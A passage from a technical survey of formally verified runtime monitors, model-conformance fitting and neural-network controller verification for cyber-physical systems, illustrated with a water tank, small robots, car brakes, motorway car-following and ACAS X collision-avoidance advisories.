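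For the tank, the fallback can be any command the verified controller might issue, such as closing the inlet or opening the outlet fully. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) proves two theorems about when a fallback works. If a command fails the controller monitor, replacing it with the fallback preserves the invariant, provided the physics follows the model. If a reading fails the model monitor, the theorem assumes that the fallback was already in use from the last state that fitted the model, and that the physics followed the model from then on. The second assumption is odd, because the failed reading means the tank has just departed from the model.

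The reading of 9.9 shows how much depends on it. Suppose the fallback closes the inlet, and consider three faults that could all have produced the same reading:

- The inlet lets in 0.3 litres per second more than ordered, whatever the order. Closing it still leaves 0.3 flowing in, and the level reaches 10.05 half a second later. Opening the outlet fully would have lowered it to 9.55.
- The inlet lets in 20 per cent more than ordered. Closing it stops the flow, and the level stays at 9.9.
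- The inlet has the first fault and the outlet is blocked too. Now neither response prevents an overflow.

Engineers can design for the first of these by choosing the outlet as the fallback and including the leak in δ. This works only if δ is at most 1 litre per second, the outlet's maximum drain rate. With a larger δ, a full tank might keep filling even with the outlet wide open, and no controller could prevent it.

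*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that the backup controller doesn't have to be proved safe in advance if software checks its safety during operation. Engineers can therefore use backups that are hard to verify, including neural networks. But the check has to predict what the backup will do next, so it still needs a model of how the machine will respond.

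### Readings that are never exact

The model monitor for the tank requires x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, so if the right-hand side is 9.75, it rejects a reading of 9.74. With a real sensor, it would raise an alarm in almost every cycle, and the fallback would end up controlling the tank.

The 2014 paper's answer is to put the expected errors into the model. Mitsch and Platzer give a version of the tank in which the sensor may be off by up to u litres, the clock may run slow by a fraction c, and the real inflow may be up to d times the order. With a measured level of xₛ, the largest allowed inflow becomes

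(m − xₛ − u)(1 − c)/(dε).

The limit at a reading of 9 falls from 2 to about 1.55 for a sensor error of 0.1 litres, a clock that runs 5 per cent slow and an inflow 10 per cent above the order. The controller is now conservative enough, but the theorem requires the monitor to observe every quantity that changes, and the true level is no longer observable.

In their 2018 work, Mitsch and Platzer allow for sensor error by assuming that a reading is never more than Δ away from the true value. Their monitor checks whether some true level within Δ of the old reading could lead, in one run of the model, to some true level within Δ of the new reading. For the tank, the new reading may therefore differ from the predicted one by up to 2Δ. If Δ is 0.05 litres and the controller ordered 1.5, any reading between 9.65 and 9.85 passes, and 9.9 still raises an alarm. If Δ is 0.1, any reading between 9.55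 and 9.95 passes, so the monitor misses the fault when the sensor is less accurate.

The monitor accepts a reading if some possible true level explains it, but the controller must be safe for every possible true level, both now and after the next reading. When Δ is 0.05 litres, the true level may be 0.05 above the current reading, the next reading may be 0.05 above the true level at that time, and the controller must then allow for a true level 0.05 above that next reading. These margins total 0.15 litres, which lowers the maximum inflow at a reading of 9 from 2 to 1.7.

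A monitor that compares only two readings at a time can miss a slow drift. Suppose the inlet is closed but leaks, and successive readings are 9.00, 9.08 and 9.16. With Δ at 0.05, two readings of a constant level can differ by up to 0.1, so both pairs pass. Mitsch and Platzer prove that over n cycles the true value can drift up to 2Δ(n + 1) from the model's prediction without any pair failing.

They solve this by carrying forward the range of possible true levels. The first reading puts the true level between 8.95 and 9.05, and the second puts it between 9.03 and 9.13. Since the level should not have changed, only values in both ranges, from 9.03 to 9.05, remain possible. The third reading puts the level at 9.11 or higher, which is above that range, so the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor doesn't have to store all the earlier readings, because the range contains everything it needs from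 them.

In simulations of the tank with random sensor errors, about 94 per cent of the steps that the monitor passed did comply with the model. The monitor passed about 93 per cent of all compliant steps and raised false alarms on the rest. With perfect sensors, it classified every step correctly, even when the simulation disturbed the valves.

The proofs assume that the sensor's reading stays within Δ of the true level. If the float sticks at 9 litres while the controller orders an inflow of 1.5, the monitor can detect the fault because the reading should rise and doesn't. But if the controller has closed the inlet and the inlet leaks, the stuck reading matches the model while the tank overflows. Mitsch and Platzer leave such faults to sensor fusion, which compares several sensors and discards outliers.

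### A small robot driving towards an obstacle

A correctly designed monitor may still fail as software, for instance because of a rounding error or a compiler bug. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) therefore built *VeriPhy*, a chain of tools that turns a verified model into machine code and proves that each step preserves safety. KeYmaera X proves the model safe and generates the monitors. A second theorem prover, Isabelle/HOL, proves that a monitor using the computer's arithmetic never accepts anything it would reject using exact arithmetic. CakeML, a compiler that has itself been proved correct, then produces the machine code.

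To handle rounding, the program stores each number as an interval with whole-number ends, so a comparison can be true, false or unknown. If the controller monitor's result is false or unknown, the program uses the fallback.

Bohrer and colleagues tested the result on a GoPiGo3, a small robot built around a Raspberry Pi computer. In the model, the robot is a distance d from an obstacle. If d is at least εV, the farthest the robot could travel before its next decision, it may drive at any speed up to V. Otherwise it has to stop. The real robot's top speed was 25 centimetres per second and its control cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, so at full speed it needed 5.5 centimetres of free space to keep going. It also rolled about 2.5 centimetres after the order to stop. The model assumes an instant stop, so the team subtracted this distance from the sensor readings.

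The robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove straight at it, at set speeds between 10 and 25 centimetres per second. Some runs used a correct controller, and others used a deliberately faulty one that jumped to full speed near the obstacle. The controller monitor detected the fault, and the fallback took over about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle and stopped the robot about 2.6 centimetres from it. When the obstacle moved away, the robot followed it and stopped again close to the obstacle's final position. When the obstacle moved towards the robot, the robot stopped before reaching it.

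The monitor for the physics, which Bohrer and colleagues call the plant monitor, avoids the tank's equality problem in a different way. It doesn't check that the robot has moved exactly as far as the speed and time predict. The safety proof needs only a weaker condition, that the measured distance is enough for the rest of the cycle:

d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺)

A 3-centimetre error in a reading makes no difference when the obstacle is half a metre away, so there are few false alarms. But a real deviation also goes unnoticed until it becomes dangerous. If the robot drives at full speed and takes a reading 0.2 seconds into a 0.22-second cycle, the plant monitor raises an alarm only when the remaining distance is below half a centimetre.

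When the plant monitor fails, Bohrer and colleagues' program stops the verified loop and hands control to a fallback, which is whatever emergency routine the user has written. They state that they can't guarantee safety after this failure, and by then the fallback may not be able to help. They simulated this case with large sensor disturbances and with an obstacle that moved to cause a collision, and the monitor detected both. They report in the text that the fallback kept the simulated robot safe, but in the graph's caption they describe these runs as collisions caused by the environment.

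The proof also assumes that each sensor reading is exact, although Bohrer and colleagues note that wider intervals could represent sensor error. The real laser sensor was off by up to 3 centimetres, so the team added a safety margin of about that size. The sensor also detected obstacles only about 94 per cent of the time on a white background within two metres. Neither the margin nor the plant monitor, which uses the same readings, helps when the sensor misses an obstacle.

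## An industrial robot and a car brake modelled with sets fitted to data

The prediction monitor for the water tank needed a bound δ on how far the real flow could differ from the model, and the engineers had to supply it. Recorded data can help set such bounds. Engineers start with a slightly wrong model, add uncertain terms, and make these terms just large enough for the model to allow everything the machine did in tests.

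Althoff and Dolan (2012), in *Reachability Computation of Low-Order Models*, used this idea for an automated car that checks its planned manoeuvres while driving. The check must be fast, so it uses a simple model of the car. Althoff and Dolan added a disturbance to this model so that its reachable set would contain the behaviour of a much more detailed model. To test this, they used rapidly exploring random trees, a search method that steers the detailed model into many different states, and checked whether any of these states lay outside the simple model's reachable set. The search can show that the disturbance is too small, but it can't prove that the disturbance is large enough.

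Choosing the size of the uncertainty is the hard part. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) describes older methods in which engineers first fix the error bounds and then compute which parameters fit the data. There may be no such parameters if the bounds are too small, while bounds that are too large make the model allow far more than it should. Newer methods treat the bounds as unknowns. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (Liu, Schürmann and Althoff, 2021) showed that, for linear models, the bounds can then be found with a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly even with thousands of unknowns. Two papers from 2026 take this approach further, one with an industrial robot and the other with a car brake.

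### Three ways for a model to cover a system

A test case fixes a starting state and a planned sequence of inputs, such as commanded brake pressures. The same test case can produce different traces, because disturbances and sensor errors vary from run to run. Let Yₖ be the set of outputs that are possible at time step k, and T the set of possible output traces. There are three main conformance relations, each of which has to hold for every test case:

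- Reachset conformance: Yₖ(system) ⊆ Yₖ(model) at every step k. Whatever the system can output at a given moment, the model can output at that moment too.
- Trace conformance: T(system) ⊆ T(model). The model can reproduce every complete output trace of the system.
- Simulation conformance: Z(system) ⊆ Z(model), where Z is the set of traces that record the internal state as well as the output. The model has to reproduce both at once.

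Simulation conformance implies trace conformance, which implies reachset conformance. Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues (2019) surveyed these and several other relations in *Model Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems*. An earlier version appears in a project report by Rausch and Oehlerking (2018), *Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process*, which notes that reachset and trace conformance differ only in the order of "for every time" and "there is a model trace". Under reachset conformance, for every real trace and every time, there is a model trace that agrees with the real one at that time. Under trace conformance, for every real trace, there is a model trace that agrees with it for every time.

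Lützow and colleagues illustrate the difference with a pendulum hanging at rest. The only disturbance shifts its angle by a or −a in the first time step. The shifted pendulum has no speed yet, so in the model its angle doesn't change in the next step. The reachable set is therefore {−a, a} at both steps. The sequence "a, then −a" stays inside the reachable sets, but the pendulum can't produce it. From the reachable sets alone, an engineer can prove that the angle never exceeds a, but not that the pendulum stays on the same side.

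The braking car has the same problem if each modelled stop has one constant braking rate between 6.6 and 8 m/s². A real car whose brakes start at 8 and fade to 6.6 stays within the model's range of positions at every moment, but it follows none of the model's traces. A proof that the car never enters a certain region therefore applies to this car, but a proof that the brakes never fade during a stop does not.

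Reachset conformance transfers safety properties of the output from the model to the real system. Trace conformance also transfers properties in linear temporal logic, which can describe the order of events, for example that torque always rises after pressure does. Simulation conformance also transfers properties of the internal state, but engineers can check it only if they can measure that state. For simple safety properties, the survey recommends reachset conformance, because the stricter relations make a conformant model unnecessarily hard to find.

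Lützow and Althoff call reachset conformance necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties. It is necessary if every safety property must transfer, because if the real system can reach even one output that the model excludes, someone could declare that output unsafe, and the model would then yield a false proof that the system never reaches it. A single property can still transfer without conformance. Platzer's real bouncing ball leaves the model at the first bounce but still never rises above its starting height.

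### How ConfID fits the sets

ConfID is the method that Lützow and colleagues developed to fit a model for any of the three relations. It works in five steps, shown here for a pendulum with a motor:

1. Engineers choose a nominal model, from physics or from an earlier fit. For the pendulum, with angle θ, angular velocity ω and time step Δt, it is

   θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + Δt·ωₖ + wₖ

   ωₖ₊₁ = ωₖ + Δt·(τₖ − (g/l)·sin θₖ)

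   yₖ = θₖ + vₖ

   where τ is the scaled motor torque, w a disturbance, v the sensor noise and y the measured angle.
2. They add uncertainty sets with a fixed shape and an unknown size. The simplest shape is a box, with one scaling factor for each uncertain quantity. The pendulum has five factors, for the initial angle, the initial velocity, the torque, the disturbance and the noise.
3. The software replaces the nonlinear model with a linear approximation around the planned motion, because nobody can compute the reachable sets of most nonlinear models exactly.
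4. For every measured trace, the software requires an explanation, which is a set of deviations that would make the linear model produce the measured values. Each deviation has to stay within its scaling factor. These are the containment constraints.
5. A linear program finds the scaling factors that satisfy all the constraints and give the smallest reachable sets.

The nonlinear model must still cover everything the linear one covers. ConfID therefore estimates the largest possible linearisation error and adds that much uncertainty to the nonlinear model, so that the added uncertainty can cancel the error.

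The three relations differ only in step 4. For reachset conformance, each moment of a trace can have its own explanation. For trace conformance, one explanation has to fit the whole trace. For simulation conformance, the software restarts from each measured state, and the explanation has to fit only the next step. Trace conformance is stricter than reachset conformance but gives a smaller optimisation problem, because it doesn't need a separate explanation for each step. For a ten-step pendulum trace, trace conformance needs 32 auxiliary unknowns and reachset conformance needs 185.

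The braking car gives a linear program small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the nominal braking rate is 7.3 m/s². From 50 mph, the model predicts that the car has travelled 18.7 metres after one second and 30.1 after two. In a test, the car travels 0.3 metres further than predicted after one second and 1.2 metres further after two. There are two uncertain quantities, a deviation of up to α in the braking rate and a sensor error of up to β. A braking rate that is lower by 1 m/s² adds half a metre after one second and two metres after two, so the constraints are

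0.5α + β ≥ 0.3 and 2α + β ≥ 1.2.

The left-hand sides also equal how much the model's range widens at the two times, so the linear program minimises their sum, 2.5α + 2β. The solution is α = 0.6 and β = 0, with a sum of 1.5. Attributing the mismatch to the sensor alone would require β = 1.2 and give a sum of 2.4.

If the engineers had measured the position only after two seconds, both explanations would have widened the range by 1.2 metres, and the engineers could not have used the data to tell which was right, as in Smith and Doyle's test. The linear program favours the explanation with the smallest sets over the recorded period, which may not be the true cause. If it attributes the effect of weak brakes to sensor error, the model may cover the first two seconds of a stop but not the rest.

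### How many traces are enough

A fitted model covers every trace in the data by construction. To estimate how often it will cover a new one, Lützow and colleagues use scenario theory, which studies optimisation problems whose constraints come from random samples. If d is the number of scaling factors and n the number of measured traces, the expected coverage is at least

1 − d/(n + 1).

Suppose engineers record n + 1 traces, set one aside at random and fit the model to the others. In a linear program with d unknowns, at most d traces determine the solution, and removing any other trace doesn't change it. If the trace set aside is one of those others, fitting with or without it gives the same model, so the model covers it. The chance of setting aside one of the d decisive traces is at most d/(n + 1). For the pendulum with five factors and 500 traces, this is 5/501, so the expected coverage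 is at least 99 per cent. The auxiliary unknowns don't count towards d because each belongs to a single trace.

This figure is an average over all the data sets that the engineers might have collected, and an unlucky data set can give a worse model. A second bound deals with this. For any allowed miss rate ε, the probability that the data produce a model with coverage of at least 1 − ε is at least

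1 − Σ C(n, i)·εⁱ·(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i traces out of n. This probability is called the confidence. With five factors and 500 traces, the model covers at least 95 per cent of new cases, with a confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁶. Raising the coverage to 98 per cent at the same confidence takes about 1,160 traces.

With a single factor, the sum reduces to (1 − ε)ⁿ, the calculation in the first section for 300 braking tests without a miss. Those tests gave 95 per cent confidence that coverage was above 99 per cent. If engineers had used the same tests to fit five factors, the confidence would be about 18 per cent, because each extra factor makes the data easier to fit and a good fit is therefore weaker evidence.

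Both bounds assume that the recorded traces and the new one are independent draws from the same distribution, that the linear program has a unique solution, and that the nominal model and the shapes of the sets don't depend on the traces used to fit the factors. They don't assume a particular probability distribution for the disturbances.

### A pendulum, a quadrotor and an industrial robot

Lützow and colleagues first tested the bounds on a simulated pendulum that was 5 per cent longer than in the nominal model. They fitted models to between 50 and 200 traces, using 200 random data sets for each combination of size and relation, and tested each model on 1,000 new traces. The average coverage was always above the first bound. At 99 per cent confidence, coverage could have fallen below the second bound for up to 24 of the 2,400 models, but it did so for only five. The bounds were conservative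 partly because, for reachset and trace conformance, fewer than three traces on average determined the solution, rather than the five the theory allows for.

The second system was a simulated quadrotor flying in a vertical plane, with 5 per cent more mass and rotational inertia than the model. Without the extra uncertainty for linearisation errors, the coverage of the simulation-conformant models dropped from about 90 per cent to 70 per cent as the disturbances grew. Adding it kept coverage at about 96 per cent but made the sets up to 30 per cent larger.

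The third system was a KUKA KR300 R2500, an industrial robot with six joints, for which other researchers had published measurements. The nominal model combines the equations of rigid-body motion with a friction model. Lützow and colleagues fitted the friction model on two of the robot's trajectories and used the other 34 for the uncertainty sets. Giving each uncertain quantity its own factor would have required at least 24 factors, and with 200 traces the first bound could then have guaranteed at most 88 per cent coverage. They therefore made several quantities share factors, using seven factors for reachset and trace conformance and 13 for simulation conformance.

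The table gives the results for trace conformance, with 200 traces for each fit and averages over 50 data sets:

| System | Scaling factors | Guaranteed expected coverage | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (simulated) | 5 | 98% | 98% |
| Quadrotor (simulated) | 16 | 92% | 97% |
| KUKA robot (measured data) | 7 | 97% | 98% |

For the pendulum and the quadrotor, the models fitted for reachset conformance reproduced none of the new traces, although their reachable sets were about as large as those of the trace-conformant models. So the problem in the pendulum example also occurs in practice. The reachset-conformant models can be used to prove that the quadrotor stays out of a certain region, but not to prove properties about the order of events in its flight. Simulation-conformant models of the quadrotor satisfied all three relations, but their sets were 67 per cent larger.

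Lützow and colleagues compared ConfID with two simpler methods that use the same nominal model. One fits the factors on part of the data and uses the rest to choose a single number that rescales them all. It chooses this number by conformal prediction, a statistical technique for setting error margins. The other puts a box around the prediction errors and rescales it in the same way. Average coverage was similar for all three, but ConfID varied less between data sets. For the quadrotor, its reachset coverage was at least 90 per cent for all 50 data sets, while one simpler method fell below that for up to 12 of them and the other for up to 16. The box method's trace-conformant models also had larger sets than ConfID's, by about 30 per cent for the quadrotor and 10 per cent for the robot. The comparison leaves out most published methods, which replace the nominal model or work only with a particular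 verification algorithm.

The robot's friction changes very steeply when a joint is almost at rest, and the estimated linearisation error of the simulation-conformant models grew without limit over several steps. Some of the robot's coverage figures therefore apply only to the linear approximation.

The guarantee for the robot is narrower than 97 per cent coverage might suggest. Each test case lasts half a second, but a robot works for hours. If one window in fifty falls outside the model, this happens about once every 25 seconds of continuous operation. The windows for fitting and testing also come from the same 34 trajectories, so the guarantee covers new moments in those movements and does not extend to new tasks. The team also smoothed the recordings with a low-pass filter, so the model may not cover any fast vibration that the filter removed.

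### One model for dry, wet and corroded brakes

In the other 2026 paper, Lützow and colleagues in Munich and Karlsruhe model a car brake on a test bench. A hydraulic unit builds up the commanded pressure after a dead time of 0.14 seconds, and the caliper presses the pads against the disc. The braking torque is the product of pressure, piston area, disc radius and friction coefficient. The friction coefficient changes with temperature, water, rust and wear.

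The team ran eight tests, T1 to T8. In each test, they conditioned the disc with a series of milder brake applications, then braked hard from 100 km/h at 54 bar and recorded 1.5 seconds of the hard application. The tests differed in temperature and in whether the disc was dry, wet or corroded. Fitting a separate conventional model to each combination of these conditions would require 96 models. A single conventional model fitted to T3 to T8 had a mean-square pressure error almost eight times that of the worst model fitted to an individual test.

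Lützow and colleagues instead added six uncertain terms to the single model and fitted their sizes to T3 to T8. Three of the fitted sizes were zero. The resulting reachable sets enclosed all six tests, as well as T1 and T2, which the team had not used for fitting.

The paper describes this as covering unseen conditions with a statistical guarantee, but with six factors and six tests, the first bound guarantees an expected coverage of only 1 − 6/7, or about 14 per cent. Even this figure is doubtful, because the team fitted the nominal model to the same six tests. The two validation tests, T1 and T2, add little evidence. Both were dry, because the team chose T3 to T8 to include every individual condition, and a model with only 50 per cent coverage would pass two independent tests a quarter of the time. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that useful guarantees would need many more tests, with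 varying brake commands. With six factors, an expected coverage of 95 per cent would require at least 119 tests.

### A late software change and a sealed hydraulic unit

Late in development, engineers often change a part or some software. In the example, they doubled the gain of the pressure controller, which made the pressure rise faster. In a new test, T9, the pressure left the old model's reachable set between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds.

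The team updated the model without going back to the old data. They used a linear program to find new uncertainty sets that covered the new test, T9, and contained the old sets scaled by a factor λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 1 the new model allows everything the old one did, and with λ = 0 the old sets have no influence. The team chose 0.99 because a single new test is a poor basis for discarding the old ones. The bound on the pressure term grew from 1.30 to 1.71, and the bound on the torque term grew from 0.27 to 0.73.

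The updated model covers T9 by construction, but one test of the changed brake can't support a coverage guarantee. Lützow and colleagues suggest that engineers with no new measurements enlarge the sets by a margin based on experience, but state that this gives no statistical guarantee until new data arrive.

Suppliers often sell components without revealing how they work. To imitate this, the team treated the hydraulic unit as a black box and trained a small neural network, with 16 hidden neurons, to predict the next pressure from the last ten pressures and commands. They added 18 uncertain terms to the network and its output. The linear program set 16 of them to zero, and the remaining two were enough to enclose all eight pressure recordings. The reachable sets were wider than those of the physics-based model.

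This allows a learned component to be used in a reachability proof without anyone having to understand its weights. But the network has 353 weights and biases, and the team trained it on the same eight tests they used to fit the uncertainty. Its errors may be smaller on those tests than on new ones, in which case the fitted sets would be too small.

### Joining models of separate parts

Lützow and colleagues also fitted a friction model that predicts torque from measured pressure, and connected it to the network. Their main theorem states that if each part's model is reachset-conformant, so is the model of the whole, for three kinds of connection:

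- In series, the hydraulic model's set contains the real pressure. The friction model receives this whole set as its input, so its output set contains the real torque.
- In parallel, each model's set contains the real output of its part, so the set of all combinations contains the real combination.
- In a feedback loop, the input at each step may depend only on earlier outputs. If the model's sets contain all the real outputs so far, they also contain the next input, and therefore the next output.

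Engineers can build any block diagram made from these connections by repeating them. They can also test the parts separately. With three parts and four versions of each, they would test 12 models instead of 64 complete systems.

The whole model can miss a new trace only if at least one part's model misses its portion of the trace, so the overall miss rate is at most the sum of the parts' miss rates. Two parts with 99 per cent coverage each give at least 98 per cent together, even if their failures are related. With n tests per part, the expected coverage of the whole model is at least 1 − d/(n + 1), where d is now the total number of factors. Fitting the whole system at once gives the same bound.

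The guarantee requires each part to be tested under conditions similar to those in the complete system. A supplier who tests a caliper with slow, smooth pressure changes learns little about how it behaves when a controller makes the pressure jump.

Joining models also tends to widen the sets. A reachable set doesn't record which pressure followed which, so the friction model has to allow for pressures that jump from the top of the range to the bottom between steps, as with the impossible pendulum. The joined brake model did enclose the measured torques, but its sets were wider than those of either the friction model alone or the physics-based model of the whole brake. With 21 factors and eight tests, the coverage bound is negative and guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing an expected coverage of 95 per cent would take at least 419 tests.

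### Rare conditions and sets that grow too large

Even with enough tests, coverage is an average over operating conditions. If one stop in a thousand happens on ice, there is about a 61 per cent chance that 500 randomly chosen stops include none on ice. The fitted model may then miss every icy stop and still have overall coverage well above 95 per cent. Coverage also doesn't distinguish between a car that stops a centimetre outside the predicted range and one that stops 20 metres outside it.

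Engineers can add stops on ice to the tests so that the model covers them, but Lützow and colleagues note that the bounds then apply to the mix of conditions in the tests, not the mix on the road. Using the model can also change the mix. If a planner uses the fitted sets to choose faster manoeuvres than those in the data, the new traces come from a different distribution.

Covering more conditions makes the sets larger, as it did for the braking car once its model included wet roads. The brake model has the same drawback, since its reachable sets are almost identical for dry, wet and corroded discs. Separate models for wet and dry discs could have smaller sets, but each would need its own tests, and the car would need a reliable way to detect which one applies.

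Rausch and Oehlerking describe this as a trade-off between how reliably a model covers the system and how useful it is for verification. The two 2026 papers measure coverage and the size of the sets, but their experiments don't check the sets against an unsafe region, so it is still unknown whether the brake model is precise enough to prove an acceptable stopping distance.

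## Learned controllers for cars and aircraft held to a proved rule

In the brake model, a neural network predicted how a sealed component would respond. A network can also be the controller that determines when a car brakes or which way an aircraft turns. The proof for the water tank covers any controller whose commands obey the rule for the inflow, including a network. To hold a network to such a rule, engineers can check every action while the machine runs and override the ones that break the rule, or they can prove beforehand that the network obeys the rule for every input.

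In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer tried both on a simulated car following another car along a single motorway lane. The task was a case study for ABZ 2025, a conference on formal methods, and came with a written specification and a driving simulator called highway-env.

### A rule for following another car

The model lets the car in front brake or accelerate at any moment. Suppose its position is y, its speed is w and its brakes deliver at most B. The following car has position x and speed v, decides at least once every T seconds, and has brakes that deliver at least b. Both cars have length L. Like the two-car proof by Strauss and Mitsch, the rule compares the points where the cars would stop:

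x + v²/(2b) + L < y + w²/(2B)

If this condition holds, the following car can avoid a crash by braking, however hard the car in front brakes. The right-hand side never shrinks, because it assumes the car in front brakes as hard as possible. The left-hand side doesn't grow while the following car brakes at b or harder. The condition is therefore an invariant, provided the controller never takes an action that could break it before the next decision.

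Accelerating at rate a for T seconds moves the car forward by vT + aT²/2. It also raises the speed, so the car then needs more room to brake. Together, these effects add (1 + a/b)(vT + aT²/2) to the left-hand side.

The network has three outputs, which are scores for braking, holding the speed and accelerating, and the car takes the action with the highest score. Prebet and colleagues used ModelPlex to derive a monitor from the rule, then simplified it and proved the short version equivalent. For a car that satisfies the invariant, the monitor comes down to three conditions:

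- The car may always brake.
- It may hold its speed if the inequality is still true with vT added to the left-hand side.
- It may accelerate at rate A if the inequality is still true with (1 + A/b)(vT + AT²/2) added to the left-hand side.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, b is 5, B is 8, A is 5 and the controller decides every second. The following car needs 40 metres to stop and the car in front needs 25, so if the following car brakes at once, a gap of more than 15 metres between the bumpers is enough. The following car may hold its speed if the gap is more than 35 metres, and accelerate if the gap is more than 60.

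KeYmaera X took about 15 seconds to prove that a car obeying the rule never hits the one in front. The proof holds for any number of decisions and any values of the constants. A mirrored rule covers a car with another behind it, but the model does not include lane changes.

### The same network with and without a guard

The simulator did not match its specification, in which the "brake" action always slows a moving car. The networks supplied with the case study instead raised or lowered a target speed in steps of 5. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would respond to "brake" by lowering the target to 15 and speeding up. A monitor that always accepts braking would be useless for such a car. Prebet and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, to train a new network that controlled acceleration directly.

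They tested two guards based on the monitor. One brakes whenever the chosen action fails the monitor, as in the VeriPhy robot. The other picks the highest-scoring action that passes, so a car that may not accelerate can still hold its speed. In 1,000 runs, the car in front made an emergency stop and the following car could brake only at the weakest rate in the specification. Every run started in a state that satisfied the invariant, so a crash was always avoidable.

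| Controller | Runs that ended in a crash | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 99.6% | 5.44 |
| Unsafe actions replaced by braking | 0% | 16.47 |
| Best-scoring allowed action | 0% | 16.47 |

The unguarded network earned an average reward of 17.63 in the simulator's ordinary traffic, so its training had seemed successful. The other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which physicists developed to study congestion, and they rarely brake hard. The simulator also gave the learning car full braking power at all times, although the specification allows for less. The network therefore had little chance to learn how much room it might need.

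The proof implies that a guarded car never crashes if the simulator behaves like the model. But this simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range, and its physics differed enough from the model that a full check would have switched off the second guard in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore reduced that check to whether the car's state still satisfied the invariant. This makes the zero in the last row partly an experimental result. A thousand runs without a crash give 95 per cent confidence that the crash rate is below 0.3 per cent in runs of this type.

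### Checking the network for every input

A guard needs a safe action to fall back on and has to run for as long as the machine does. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, introduced a method called VerSAILLE that uses the same monitor formula before the machine runs. It turns the formula into a specification for the network:

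invariant(input) → monitor(input, output)

The network's output must pass the monitor whenever the input describes a state that satisfies the invariant. A network verifier searches for an input that satisfies the invariant but leads to an action the monitor forbids. If the verifier shows that no such input exists, a car controlled by this network is safe in the model for an unlimited time.

The guarantee has no time limit because KeYmaera X has already proved that the physics preserves the invariant after any action that passes the monitor. The verifier only has to analyse a single decision, without solving differential equations. Other tools follow the network and the physics together from step to step. Their approximation errors add up, so their guarantees usually cover only seconds of operation.

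The specification is hard to check because it contains terms such as v²/(2b), and most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed a second method, Mosaic, for networks built from ReLUs. A ReLU is a unit that outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If one fixes which units output zero, the whole network becomes a linear function, so the network divides its inputs into regions and is linear in each. Mosaic works as follows:

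1. It replaces the curved boundaries in the specification with straight segments that err on the safe side.
2. It splits the specification into pieces that an existing verifier can handle.
3. Whenever the verifier reports a violation, Mosaic finds the whole region of inputs on which the network is the same linear function.
4. It checks that region against the original curved conditions and discards it if the violation came only from the straight segments.

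The last step makes the method complete as well as sound, meaning that it reports a violation if and only if one exists within the given range of inputs.

For the highway network, the verifier found 14,917 regions of unsafe inputs in 3.6 hours. Prebet and colleagues started the simulator from one input in each region. This produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which the car could have avoided by braking, and 3,593 crashes when the car in front made an emergency stop.

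They then trained a second, smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, under harder conditions. Four out of five training runs started in states that satisfied the invariant, and at each decision the other cars had a 15 per cent chance of beginning an emergency stop. The new network never crashed in 1,000 test runs behind a braking car, which started from randomly chosen states. The verifier, which searches specifically for states in which the network fails, still found 11,059 regions of unsafe inputs. These led to 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with emergency stops. This check covered up to four other cars and the first covered only one, so the counts do not show that the second network was worse.

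In 181 of the simulations in ordinary traffic and 40 of those with emergency stops, the car would have crashed even if it had braked, which the proof rules out. This happened because the simulator moves the cars in coarse time steps. With finer steps, braking prevented these crashes, but the network's own choice still led to a crash in almost all cases.

Neither highway network passed verification, so the verification only found faults, and a safe car would still need the guard. Teuber and colleagues got a similar result with a network that steered a simulated airship in wind. It performed very well on average but was unsafe for a large part of its inputs, because it could not handle certain unlikely gusts.

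The size of the network also limits the method. In the worst case, the work doubles with each additional ReLU, and the largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 ReLUs. Some verifiers handle networks with hundreds of thousands, but they check only small neighbourhoods around individual inputs.

Both routes also need someone to supply a proved rule. Software tools can compute some rules by looking for the largest set of states from which some action always keeps the system safe. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) points out that these tools round their numbers, so their results are not rigorous until a theorem prover such as KeYmaera X has checked them.

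### A table of advice for pilots

Research on aircraft collision avoidance shows that a safety guarantee depends heavily on exactly what one proves. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X, a family of systems, to succeed TCAS, which large aircraft use now. The version for airliners can advise the pilot to climb, to descend, not to climb or not to descend. It aims to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Its designers used optimisation to fill a large table with a score for each possible piece of advice in each situation. The scores include a large penalty for near collisions and a small one for every alert, because pilots stop trusting a system that interrupts them too often.

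Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, worked out, independently of the table, when a piece of advice is safe. In their model, the other aircraft keeps a constant velocity and the two aircraft approach at a constant horizontal speed. The pilot responds within a stated delay and accelerates vertically at at least a stated rate until reaching the advised speed.

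One possible advisory tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) or more. If a pilot flying level responds immediately, accelerates upward at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, and then holds 25 feet per second, the aircraft has climbed 25t − 39 feet after t seconds, once it has reached that speed. Every other permitted response takes the aircraft higher, so gaining 100 feet on an intruder at the same altitude takes at most 5.6 seconds. If the aircraft approach each other at 500 feet per second, the advice is safe at distances above about 3,300 feet. If the pilot flies level for another five seconds before responding, that distance rises to about 5,800 feet.

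Jeannin and colleagues proved general conditions of this kind in KeYmaera X and compared them with version 13 of the ACAS X table. Checking all 648 billion situations for which the table stores scores took about eight days on ten computers. They counted a situation as a counterexample if the table's advice failed the proved condition while some other advice passed it.

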